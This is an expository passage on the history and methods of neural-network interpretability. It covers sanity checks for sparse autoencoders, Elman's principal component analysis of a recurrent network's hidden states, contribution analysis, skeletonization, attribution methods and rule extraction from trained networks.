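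The SAEs found different features in the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity spread across tokens. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, while in the random models most directions continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. The scores did not reflect the trained models' more abstract features. They separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and earlier work by Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in single-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

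The problem also affects methods other than SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper cites similar results for many methods of explaining networks, including some based on intervention, and proposes testing every finding against a network with the same architecture and random weights. Other comparisons answer narrower questions. For example, randomizing a single block of layers can show whether a finding depends on what that block learned.

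Some methods have since done better on this test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw dimensions of language models, without an SAE. In random versions of two models, none of 175 features reached the threshold for discovery, although 11 did in a random version of a third. Average scores in the random models were still above chance, which the paper attributes to similarities between input vectors that survive random weights. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs trained identically on one small language model and on a random copy of it. A statistic based on the geometry of the SAE's directions distinguished the trained model from the random one at all ten layers examined, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

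Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. When they forced each direction to stay close to its random starting point, the descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, and edits made through the SAE worked about equally well. These directions were not fully random, because the required cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction still allows a learned component up to 0.6 times the length of the whole vector. With the directions frozen, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

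NETtalk's comparison of different starting weights also has a modern counterpart. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the reconstruction of the hidden states or on GPT-2's predictions. Together, these unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run, but each SAE divided it into different directions. Similarly, NETtalk's three networks produced the same groupings with different units. But Sejnowski and Rosenberg retrained the whole network, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues retrained only the SAE. Their figure therefore measures how consistently SAEs describe one network, not whether another GPT-2 would learn the same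 features.

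## Principal components of hidden states: Elman's relative-clause network

A cluster tree shows which hidden states are similar, but not how a network moves from one state to the next. These transitions matter in a simple recurrent network because each new state depends on the previous state as well as the current word. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, gave this limitation as one reason for switching from clustering to principal component analysis (PCA).

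Elman's earlier tree dealt only with categories that a word keeps wherever it occurs. "Window" is always a noun, but it is the subject of "The window broke" and the object of "The boy broke the window". The tree was built from each word's average hidden state, so it had only one place for "window" and could not show this difference. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had questioned whether connectionist networks could represent such structure, and Elman wanted to see whether a trained network did.

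Plotting the hidden units directly was impractical because the new network had 70 of them. Elman also saw no guarantee that any single unit would correspond to a property of interest. PCA replaces the units with a new set of axes. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) gave evidence that in modern networks, too, principal components are a better basis for explanation than single neurons.

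### How PCA works

Suppose that a network with two hidden units has these states:

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| boys | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| sees | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.42 | 0.14 |
| see | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.42 | −0.14 |

Neither unit separates singular from plural. In unit 1, for example, the singular words have activities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the plural words have 0.7 and 0.1, so no threshold divides them.

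PCA first subtracts each unit's average, here 0.5 for both. It then computes the covariance matrix C, whose entry for units i and j is the average product of their deviations:

C_ij = average of (h_i − m_i)(h_j − m_j)

Here m_i is the average activity of unit i. Each unit has a variance of 0.10, and the covariance between them is 0.08. The principal components are the directions v that satisfy

C v = λ v

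These are the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the states along its direction. In the example, component 1 is the direction (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 0.18, and component 2 is (1, −1)/√2, with a variance of 0.02. Component 1 accounts for 90% of the total variance and component 2 for the remaining 10%. The last two columns of the table give each state's position on the new axes. Component 1 separates nouns from verbs, and component 2 separates singular from plural.

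The procedure works the same way with 70 units, and a researcher can plot one or two components at a time. To follow a sentence, the researcher marks the hidden state's position after each word and joins the points into a path.

### The relative-clause task

Elman's second network also predicted the next word, but its sentences came from a grammar that allowed relative clauses. Every sentence consisted of a noun phrase followed by a verb, which could have another noun phrase as its object. A noun phrase was a name, a noun, or a noun with a relative clause. The relative clause began with "who", and the noun it modified could be the clause's subject ("boys who chase cats") or its object ("boys who Mary chases"). Relative clauses could be nested, because a noun phrase inside one could have its own relative clause. The vocabulary of 23 words consisted of eight common nouns, the names John and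 Mary, 12 verb forms and "who", with a full stop to end each sentence. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number. "Chase" and "feed" required a direct object, "see" and "hear" could take one, and "walk" and "live" could not.

In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the network has to predict a plural verb after "chases", although the nearest noun, "Mary", is singular. "Chases" normally requires an object after it, but here its object is "boys", which came earlier. Each word has its own input unit, so nothing in the input marks "boys" as plural, or even as a noun.

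In pilot runs, the network did not learn the task when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from none to 25%, 50% and finally 75%. *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) also reported success when the network's memory, rather than its sentences, was severely limited at first.

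The mean cosine between the network's outputs and the true next-word probabilities was 0.852 on new sentences generated in the same way as those of the last phase. His earlier network scored somewhat higher, 0.916, but on a much easier task. The standard deviation was 0.259, which is large for a measure that cannot exceed 1, so some predictions were much worse than average.

In the example about Mary, the network correctly predicted a verb that requires an object after "boys who Mary" and, after "chases", a plural verb to agree with "boys" rather than another noun. (Elman wrote "singular" here, evidently by mistake.) Its hidden state therefore had to retain the fact that "boys" was plural while the network processed the relative clause. The predictions did not show how the hidden states encoded this.

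### Paths through the hidden states

To see how the network represented subject number, Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". Neither sentence had appeared in training. Both contain the same relative clause, so any difference between the hidden states during "who boys chase" must come from the first word. Along the second principal component, the hidden states for the two sentences separated at the first noun, stayed apart throughout the clause and came together at the main verb. The hidden states for the simple sentences "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" also separated at the first noun and came together after the verb, when the subject's number no longer affects what can follow.

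The paths stay apart for three words and merge at the main verb. This timing is the most informative detail, because it fits the demands of agreement. An untrained recurrent network could also keep a trace of its first word, but that trace would normally fade with each further word, which fits agreement much less well. The comparison covers only "boy" and "boys". Similar paths for "girl" and "girls" or "cat" and "cats" would give stronger support to the label "number".

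To compare verb types, Elman plotted "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy" on components 1 and 3. The subject nouns lay in the upper right of the plot and the object nouns lay below them, although the noun was always "boy". The network therefore represented the same word differently in its two roles, which the earlier tree of averages could not have shown. The three verbs also lay apart from one another, which Elman attributed to whether they take an object. But he plotted only one verb from each class, so we cannot tell from the plot alone whether the difference is between classes or between individual words. Component 4 separated nouns from verbs in general.

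The most striking plots used components 1 and 11. The path for "boy chases boy" started at the lower left with the subject, moved up and to the left for the verb, and ended in the upper middle with the object. A relative clause traced a similar path, shifted to the left and slightly down, that lay closer to whichever noun the clause modified, the subject or the object. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the second relative clause repeated the pattern with a further shift. Elman reported finding these paths in all sentences of the same grammatical form.

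Elman's network appeared to use the same pattern for each clause, shifted to indicate its depth, whereas conventional language-processing programs usually store unfinished clauses in a separate memory. Because the hidden units have limited precision, the shifted copies cannot stay distinct at ever greater depths, and the representation degraded after about three levels. This affected prediction more when a clause interrupted its main clause, because the network still had to predict a verb that agreed with the earlier subject. In sentences like "boy chases boy who chases boy", the main clause is already complete, and the depth no longer affects which words can follow.

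### What the plots leave open

Elman found the components by looking through the paths, so some could have fit the pattern by chance. Seventy components give 2,415 possible pairs of axes. In his number comparison, the network passes through four states before the main verb. Suppose the sign of the difference between the two sentences were a coin toss at each state for components unrelated to number. The probability that it stayed the same throughout would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8, so about nine of the 70 components would separate the sentences by chance. Successive states in a recurrent network are related, so the real figure would be higher.

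The result for component 2 holds up fairly well against this objection. Component 2 is one of the first that anyone would examine, its paths merge where the grammar predicts, and the network's correct verb predictions show that the hidden state contains information about number. The result for component 11 is more open to doubt because a researcher who reaches that component has had many chances to find an appealing picture. Elman claimed that the pattern held for all sentences of the same form, which helps, but he gave no measure of how closely they matched it.

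A larger problem is that PCA orders directions by variance without considering the weights from the hidden units to the output. In a note, Elman described the new axes as locating meaningful activity, "defined in terms of variance". The four states in the table show how misleading this definition can be. An output unit with a weight of 10 from unit 1 and −10 from unit 2 receives a total input of 2 for the singular words and −2 for the plural words, which the logistic function turns into 0.88 and 0.12. The output unit distinguishes number well without using component 1. If a researcher kept only component 1, which accounts for 90% of the variance, "boy" and "boys" would both become (0.8, 0.8), and the output unit would give 0.5 for every word.

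Elman's plots probably show some variation that the network did not need. In the sentence with two successive relative clauses, the correct predictions do not depend on which clause the network has reached, so it could have used the same states for both. Elman remarked that the states differed.

In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria showed how much PCA can miss. In the 1990s he trained a variant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units on 2,998 one-syllable words, until it pronounced all of them correctly. The first two components of its averaged hidden states separated vowels, consonants and silent letters. But when he plotted individual words, many irregularly pronounced words were in the wrong group. "Give", for example, was among the words with a long "i". The first three components accounted for only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so the plots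 left out most of the differences between states. A network with 30 hidden units gave only slightly better results.

Bullinaria solved this by using the output weights as axes. A hidden state's position on such an axis, adjusted for the output unit's threshold, is that unit's total input, so the plot must agree with the network's output. On these axes, "give" and the other exceptions were on the correct side of the boundary, though often near it.

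Axes based on output weights would work less well for Elman's network, which has a layer of only ten units between its 70 hidden units and the output. At most ten independent directions in the hidden state can therefore affect the current prediction, and the other 60 can matter only by influencing later states. The network has to retain the main subject's number this way during a relative clause, when the number doesn't affect the next word, so these axes could miss it entirely.

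Researchers can also use discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups chosen in advance, such as singular and plural. They then don't have to choose a component by eye, but the separation may be meaningless. Using 160 words, Bullinaria perfectly separated long "i" from short "i", but he also got perfect separation after assigning the words to two groups at random. With so many hidden units and so few words, some direction will separate almost any two groups.

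Elman noted that PCA is linear, whereas the next layer may combine the components nonlinearly, so the components may give an incomplete picture of the computation. For example, an output might depend on whether two components have the same sign, which neither component would reveal alone. He also did not alter component 2 during a relative clause to see whether the network then predicted the wrong verb. His evidence shows that the component varied with the subject's number, but not that the network used it for agreement.

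### Simplified models outside the training data

If the leading components describe how a network works, a copy that keeps only those components should behave like the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using transformers that predicted closing brackets. Their sequences used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep in training. The task resembles Elman's agreement across clauses because the network must match a closing bracket to an opening one that may be far back.

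A transformer finds the earlier bracket by attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each candidate position (its key). Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries in the second of two layers using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was almost always correct, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Replacing the keys and queries with the centres of clusters caused a similar problem.

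Friedman and colleagues found signs that the simplified networks retained coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions needed in unfamiliar cases. Their larger networks, trained to predict the next character of Java code, also showed a gap between the original and simplified versions when tested on other programming languages. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. It did not appear on more deeply nested Java code, possibly because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

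Elman calculated the principal components from the training set, and although some of his relative-clause sentences were new, they followed the grammar used in training. A description based on those components might therefore fit the network on such sentences but fail on others, such as those with deeper nesting. No one has demonstrated this failure in his network.

### Easy and hard features

Such failures may occur because a network uses a feature that accounts for very little variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) built a test in which they knew exactly what the network had to compute. A feedforward network received 32 binary inputs and had to compute two unrelated features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was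 odd. After training, the network computed both perfectly on new inputs.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters that corresponded entirely to the easy feature. With only these two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance. It needed at least four components to do better on the hard feature. Most individual units also responded more to the easy feature, so examining units one at a time would have given the same one-sided impression.

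Lampinen and colleagues identified two main causes of the gap. First, features that a network learns earlier tend to account for more variance, and training on the hard feature first reduced the gap. Second, a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These use different intermediate features, so the computation's variance can be spread over more directions.

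Learning order may have affected Elman's results. His network learned simple sentences before it saw any relative clauses, and the distinctions that simple sentences require appeared in components 1 to 4, while clause depth appeared partly in component 11. One network is not enough to establish that training order caused this. But the result suggests that a low-ranking component may matter more than its rank implies, and it gives some support to Elman's decision to look beyond the first few components.

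The subject's number may have appeared as high as component 2 because it determined which six of the 12 verb forms could follow in Elman's task, and so affected many output units. Otherwise it, too, might have been easy to miss. In transformers that Lampinen and colleagues trained on English-like sentences, a noun's identity explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. They suggested that features with more possible answers take up more variance there.

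The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and certain training settings produced a slight bias towards hard features. PCA can also work well in practice. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harlev, Engel and colleagues (2023) applied standard classifiers to the hidden states of ResNet-18, an image network. The first 100 or so components determined how well the classifiers performed, and in some layers as little as 20% of the variance was enough. This supports using leading components to sort images into classes, but it does not show what the network itself used, because the classifiers were separate from the network.

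Lampinen and colleagues do not recommend ignoring variance, since many low-variance directions are only noise. They also accept that the easy features PCA reveals can affect what a network does, but it is risky to treat a list of such features as complete. Even experiments that alter hidden states may not correct this, because researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to alter. Lampinen and colleagues expect a similar bias in sparse autoencoders, whose training minimizes the squared error in reconstructing a hidden state and therefore favours high-variance features.

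## Measuring what each hidden unit contributes to the output

Clustering and PCA of hidden states ignore a unit's outgoing weights. A very active unit has almost no effect on the output if its outgoing weight is tiny, and a unit that is nearly always off has little effect even if its weight is large. Contribution analysis, which Sanger introduced in 1989, multiplies a unit's activation by its outgoing weight.

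Suppose that an output unit with a bias of zero receives signals from three hidden units:

| Hidden unit | Activity | Weight to the output | Activity × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −1.5 | −0.90 |

The products add up to 0.49, which the logistic function turns into an output of 0.62. Unit 1 has the least effect on the output even though it is the most active of the three, and unit 2 raises the output the most despite being the least active.

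Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explain that Sanger's definition has a third factor, the sign of the target:

C_kj = V_kj h_j (2d_k − 1)

Here h_j is the activity of hidden unit j, V_kj is its weight to output unit k, and d_k is the target for that output, either 0 or 1. The term in brackets is therefore +1 or −1. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the target, and a negative one pushes it away. If the target in the example is 1, units 1 and 2 help and unit 3 hinders. If the target is 0, all three signs reverse, and only unit 3 helps.

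Sanger applied contribution analysis to a small version of NETtalk, the network that pronounces English text. The contributions form a three-dimensional array, with one for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input. The original NETtalk, with 80 hidden units and 26 output units, has 2,080 contributions for each letter it processes. Sanger therefore cut the array into two-dimensional slices and applied PCA to each.

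The slice for one output unit has a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit. Its principal components identify hidden units whose contributions to that output vary together, which shows how the network distributes one task over several units. The slice for one hidden unit has a row for each input and a column for each output unit, and its principal components show which outputs that hidden unit affects together.

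### Networks that add their own hidden units

Shultz and Elman extended the method to cascade-correlation, a learning algorithm that starts without hidden units and adds them one at a time during training. It chooses each new unit so that its activity correlates as strongly as possible with the remaining error. The new unit receives connections from all the inputs and earlier hidden units. Every input and hidden unit connects directly to the output.

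The hidden units' activities don't fully determine the output of such a network, because the inputs also connect to it directly. Contributions include these direct effects, since an input's contribution is calculated the same way as a hidden unit's, by multiplying its activity by its weight to the output. Shultz and Elman put all the contributions into one table, with a row for each input pattern and a column for each weight into an output unit, and applied PCA to it. The table still leaves out indirect effects, such as an early hidden unit's influence on the output through later hidden units, because each contribution covers only a direct connection.

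They trained networks on three kinds of problem:

- **Continuous XOR.** The network receives two coordinates, x and y, for one of 100 points in a square. Its output should be on in two opposite quadrants and off in the other two.
- **Comparative arithmetic.** The network receives two digits and a comparison number, and has to report whether the sum or product of the digits is greater than, less than or equal to that number. Some networks learned only addition, some only multiplication, and some both.
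- **Two spirals.** The network receives the coordinates of one of 194 points on two interlocking spirals and has to report which spiral it is on.

The researchers trained three networks on each task and compared the results. In XOR, two components sorted the points into four clusters, one per quadrant, although neither component had a clear role by itself. In the spirals problem, no component separated one spiral from the other, which was the one distinction the networks had to make. The most extreme scores on each component came from an hourglass-shaped region covering about half of both spirals.

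### How the sign of the target misled the analysis

Shultz and Elman suspected the sign term. Every point on one spiral has a mirror image on the other, at the same distance from the centre in the opposite direction. Suppose a sending unit has activity a for a point on spiral 2, where the target is positive, and −a for its mirror image on spiral 1, where the target is negative. With a weight V to the output, the two contributions are

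V · a · (+1) = Va

V · (−a) · (−1) = Va

The sign term makes the two contributions identical. Without it, they would be Va and −Va, and the output unit could use the difference to tell the spirals apart.

Multiplying contributions by the sign of the target can also create distinctions that the network's activity does not contain. In the addition networks, the component scores formed three clusters, one for each answer. The first component separated "greater than" from "less than", with "equal to" in the middle, and the second separated "equal to" from both. The biases of the two output units could have produced this pattern on their own. A bias acts like a sending unit that is always on, so its contribution varies only because it is multiplied by the sign of the target. The two targets were positive and negative for "greater than", negative and positive for "less than", and both positive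 for "equal to". Each answer therefore gives the two bias contributions a different pair of signs, and PCA of those contributions alone yields the same two components. In the multiplication networks, Shultz and Elman did find that bias contributions were associated with the component that separated "greater than" from "less than".

*Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks* (Shultz and Oshima-Takane, 1994) dropped the sign term, partly because a network has no access to the targets when it computes an answer. Without the sign, a contribution no longer shows whether a unit helped or hindered the right answer.

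### Bringing the weights back

Dropping the sign exposed another problem. The analyses so far had used the correlation matrix, which divides each column of the table by its standard deviation before PCA. For a column of contributions V h, where h has mean m and standard deviation σ, this gives

(V h − V m) / (|V| σ) = ±(h − m)/σ

Standardizing the contributions cancels the size of each weight. The weight's sign can still reverse the signs in a column, but this doesn't affect the components' scores. The analysis was designed to take account of the weights, but in effect it analyzed only the activities. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane therefore switched to the covariance matrix, which leaves the columns on their original scale.

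| Problem | With sign, correlation matrix | Without sign, correlation matrix | Without sign, covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous XOR | Four clusters, but no clear role for either component | Components 1 and 2 follow x and y, and component 3 follows the answer | Component 1 follows the answer (44.3% of the variance), and components 2 and 3 follow x and y |
| Arithmetic with both operations | Three components separate answers and operations only in combination | The largest components follow the inputs, and none isolates "equal to" | Component 1 separates "greater than" from "less than" (51.1%), and component 2 separates the operations (20.2%) |
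| Two spirals | Symmetries, but no separation of the spirals | Symmetries, but no separation of the spirals | Components 2 and 4 together separate all but 22 of the 194 points |

The improvement on the spirals is the most convincing result, because the networks could certainly tell the spirals apart and only the covariance version showed how. Some of the other results are less impressive than they look. In the XOR networks, x and y connect directly to the output, so the table already contains a column for each of them, multiplied by a constant. This weakens Shultz and colleagues' remark that the networks had come to represent x and y without being trained to. Similarly, the component that separated addition from multiplication was strongly associated with the input unit that specified the operation.

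On each problem the three networks made the same distinctions, although they differed considerably in detail. The three that learned the spirals, for example, had between 12 and 16 hidden units, and the signs and sizes of the weights also varied. NETtalk's cluster trees had also shown similar groupings despite different units. In both cases the agreement supports a description of what the networks distinguish, but it doesn't help assign a role to a particular unit.

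The covariance matrix also has a weakness. If two hidden units always have the same activity, and their weights to the only output are 5 and −5, their contributions vary a great deal and cancel exactly. PCA might rank this pattern first although it never affects the output. Shultz and his colleagues proposed removing a hidden unit to see whether the network lost the function of the component associated with it. This test would expose such cases, but they did not report carrying it out.

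### Skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, made removal the definition of a unit's importance. The relevance of unit j is the network's error without the unit minus its error with it:

ρ_j = E(without j) − E(with j)

In the three-unit example, suppose the target is 1 and the error is the distance between target and output. The full network's error is then 0.38. Removing unit 2 lowers the output to 0.33 and raises the error to 0.67, so its relevance is 0.29. Removing unit 3 reduces the error to 0.20, so its relevance is −0.18, and the network would do better on this input without it.

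Measuring this directly requires a separate pass through the training set for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky avoided the cost by imagining a gate α_j on each unit, which multiplies its activity before it reaches the next layer. The unit works normally when the gate is 1 and has no effect when the gate is 0. The slope of the error at α_j = 1 then gives an estimate of what closing the gate would do:

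ρ̂_j = −∂E/∂α_j

A procedure much like backpropagation finds this slope for all the units at once. For a network with one hidden layer, logistic outputs and targets of 0 and 1, the chain rule gives, for each input,

ρ̂_j = Σ_k y_k(1 − y_k) · C_kj

This estimate is Sanger's signed contribution to each output unit, multiplied by that unit's slope and summed over the outputs. In the example, the slope is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, and the estimates are 0.28 for unit 2 and −0.21 for unit 3, close to the true values of 0.29 and −0.18.

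One of Mozer and Smolensky's tasks had four on-off inputs, A to D. The output had to be on when A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the exception). With two hidden units, the network used one for the rule and the other for the exception. The rule alone gives the right answer for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. Over 100 training runs, the average estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

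That result depended on measuring error as a distance. With squared error, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which is the wrong order. The slope of the squared error contains the factor (d_k − y_k), so it shrinks as the network approaches the right answer. The network always learned the exception last, and the larger error remaining on that case inflated the estimate for the unit that handled it.

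Skeletonization uses these estimates to simplify a network by repeatedly removing the least relevant unit and retraining. In one test, the network had to distinguish eastbound from westbound trains using seven features, and either of two pairs of features was enough. Trimming the inputs from seven to two found one of these pairs in all 100 runs, while random trimming would succeed in 2 out of 21 cases, or 9.5%. But the original network had used nearly all seven features, because six of them were partly correlated with the answer, so the two-feature rule describes the trimmed, retrained network and doesn't explain how the original worked.

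The estimate can be badly wrong when an output unit is saturated, meaning its total input is so large that small changes barely change its output. If one hidden unit supplies the entire input of 6, the output is 0.998 and the slope is only about 0.0025. The estimated relevance is 0.015, but removing the unit would lower the output to 0.5, so its true relevance is 0.50.

True relevance can also mislead, because it is measured by removing one unit at a time. Suppose a second unit also contributes 6. Removing either unit leaves a total of 6 and an almost perfect output, so each has a relevance of about 0.002 and looks dispensable, but removing both lowers the output to 0.5.

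Mozer and Smolensky found that removing a hidden unit often left performance above the required level even without retraining, and inferred that the network had not spread its solution over all the available units. But duplicate units would give the same result, and so would a solution spread so thinly that no single unit mattered much.

### A reading network with 300 hidden units

Bullinaria wanted a solution spread thinly across many hidden units, because he was using his reading network to model brain damage and needed it to keep working after losing any one unit. He gave it about ten times as many hidden units as the task required. The network pronounced 98.8% of 166 made-up words correctly.

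This network has two sets of 38 output units and produces 22,800 contributions for each letter, and the training words contain 12,744 letters. Bullinaria suggested analyzing one output unit or one hidden unit at a time, as Sanger had. He also replaced the sign of the target with the sign of the output unit's total input. The two signs agree whenever the network is right, and his version uses only information available within the network.

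Bullinaria's output-weight axes placed irregular words such as "give" correctly. A word's position on an axis is the sum of the unsigned contributions, adjusted for the output unit's threshold. Clustering the hidden states, by contrast, put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint". Most of the distances between these states were similar, with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the clustering depended on small differences. The sum of the contributions therefore described the network's answers better than distances between hidden states did.

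Individual contributions were less informative. Bullinaria compared each contribution with the total input to the output unit. If the ratio is greater than 1, removing that connection reverses the sign of the total and changes the answer. In a simpler network that he had studied with Nick Chater, the answer for every input depended on at least one such contribution when the hidden layer was as small as possible, but no answer did when there were more than about 150 hidden units. It therefore makes sense to ask which unit is responsible for an answer in the small network, but in the large one there may be no such unit.

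Bullinaria did intervene on his reading network, though on the whole network instead of chosen units. Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, damaged it in six ways. The simplest was to multiply all the weights and thresholds by a number between 0 and 1. As this number falls, every hidden activity approaches 0.5, and the total input to output unit j approaches

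A_j = ½ Σ_i V_ji − θ_j

where θ_j is the unit's threshold. The average A_j was about −50, so the points for all words drifted in roughly the same direction, and those nearest a boundary crossed it first. These were mostly uncommon words with irregular pronunciations, and the damaged network tended to pronounce them as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder, make the same kind of error.

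Four other kinds of damage, including removing hidden units at random, produced a similar pattern. Capping the size of the weights did not, because it affected different words very unevenly. The summed contributions thus help explain which words fail under damage, but they don't divide the network into units with separate jobs. Bullinaria had designed the network so that such a division would be hard to find.

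### The same calculation in later networks

Like cascade-correlation networks, transformers, the networks behind current language models, give even early layers a direct route to the output, because each layer adds its result to a running total that leads there. Direct logit attribution measures what a component sends along this route. For a single neuron, it multiplies the neuron's activity by its effective weight to the score (logit) for one possible next word, holding the final rescaling of the total fixed. This product is Sanger's contribution without the sign. The method has the same limitation as Shultz and Elman's table, because it ignores the neuron's effects through later layers.

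Attribution patching includes those indirect effects by using the slope of the output with respect to a hidden activity. It estimates what would happen if the activity h took the value h′ that it has for a different input:

estimated effect = (h′ − h) · ∂L/∂h

L can be any measure of the output. If L is the error and h′ is 0, the estimate becomes −h · ∂E/∂h, which is Mozer and Smolensky's estimate of relevance. The comparison with another input is new. For example, replacing the activity for "boys" with the activity for "boy" tests the effect of number more specifically than turning the unit off. But the estimate still assumes that the slope is constant between the two activities, so saturation can make it wrong in the same way.

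*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with integrated gradients, which average the slope as the activities rise from zero to their actual values. This method gives the correct 0.50 for the saturated unit above. It gives each of the two duplicate units 0.25, which adds up to the correct total but does not show that either unit alone would have been enough.

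They computed contributions for ResNet-50, an image-classification network, on 50,000 images. They considered an array like Sanger's, with a contribution for every image, hidden unit and possible class, too large to decompose, so they measured contributions only to the class that the network ranked highest for each image. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of the usual activations. They cite neither Sanger nor Mozer and Smolensky, but they do cite 1988 work by Lehky and Sejnowski, who argued that a unit's function depends on its effects on later units as well as on its inputs.

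The patterns the autoencoder found in the contributions matched image classes more closely than those it found in the activations. Some of this may be because the contributions were measured to the output for the class the network had chosen. If the activities of a layer directly before the output never changed, its contributions would be the weights to the chosen class, and would still identify that class perfectly. The contributions of the bias units in the arithmetic networks were misleading in a similar way, because of the sign of the target.

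Melander and colleagues' experiments with removing parts of the network are better evidence because they measure a change in the network's answers. For the class "black widow", they used the two patterns most correlated with the class to choose 2% of a layer's channels, which are groups of units that apply the same filter across the image. Removing these channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and had little effect on other classes. Choosing channels by their contributions also required fewer removals than choosing them by their activations. Shultz and his colleagues had proposed this kind of test. It worked less well in a vision transformer. The main analysis also kept only positive contributions, so it provides little evidence about channels that suppress an answer.

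Attribution graphs extend the calculation from the output to the intermediate steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replace the neurons in a language model's feedforward layers with features from a learned dictionary, most of them inactive at any moment. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, so one feature's effect on the total input of another is its activity times a weight. These products are the links in a graph from the prompt to the predicted word. Sanger's contributions covered a single layer of weights, while a graph can trace an effect through many layers. The researchers can test that effect by changing a feature in the original model. The links are only as reliable as the replacement, which reproduces the original imperfectly and might compute the same answer differently. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the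 graph also does not explain why the model attended to one earlier word rather than another.

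## Turning weights into rules: knowledge-based networks and M-of-N extraction

A rule states which combinations of conditions turn a unit on, so it covers many inputs, while a contribution is a number that applies to only one. With a rule for every hidden and output unit, a reader could trace any answer back to the inputs without doing arithmetic.

By the mid-1990s, researchers had published so many rule-extraction methods that the field needed a way to classify them. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) grouped them by how much they use the network's internal structure. Its categories were decompositional methods, pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, and eclectic methods, which combine the two, for example by using the weights to guide a program that learns rules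 from examples.

The survey also set out four criteria for the quality of extracted rules. Accuracy is how often the rules classify new examples correctly, and fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network. Rules are consistent if networks trained on the same task in separate sessions yield rules that classify new examples the same way. Comprehensibility is harder to measure, and researchers usually settled for counting the rules and the conditions in each. Accuracy and fidelity can conflict. If a network misdiagnoses a patient, rules that reproduce its diagnosis are faithful to the network but inaccurate.

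### The subset method

The simplest decompositional method searches for sets of inputs that are enough to turn a unit on. It assumes that each input is either 0 or 1, and that the unit is on when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold (the bias with its sign reversed). Suppose that a unit has weights of 4 from B, C and D, a weight of −4 from E, and a threshold of 7. Any two of B, C and D send 8, which is enough as long as E is off. All three send 12, which is enough even if E is on. The method therefore produces four rules:

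- B and C and not E
- B and D and not E
- C and D and not E
- B and C and D

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used a unit of this form to show that such lists obscure a simpler rule. All four rules together require only that at least three of the conditions B, C, D and "not E" hold.

The search also takes a lot of computation. A unit with k incoming weights has 2^k subsets of inputs, which is about a thousand for 10 weights, a million for 20 and a trillion for 40. The number of rules can grow almost as fast. A unit that needs any 5 of 10 conditions has 252 separate rules, one for each way of choosing five.

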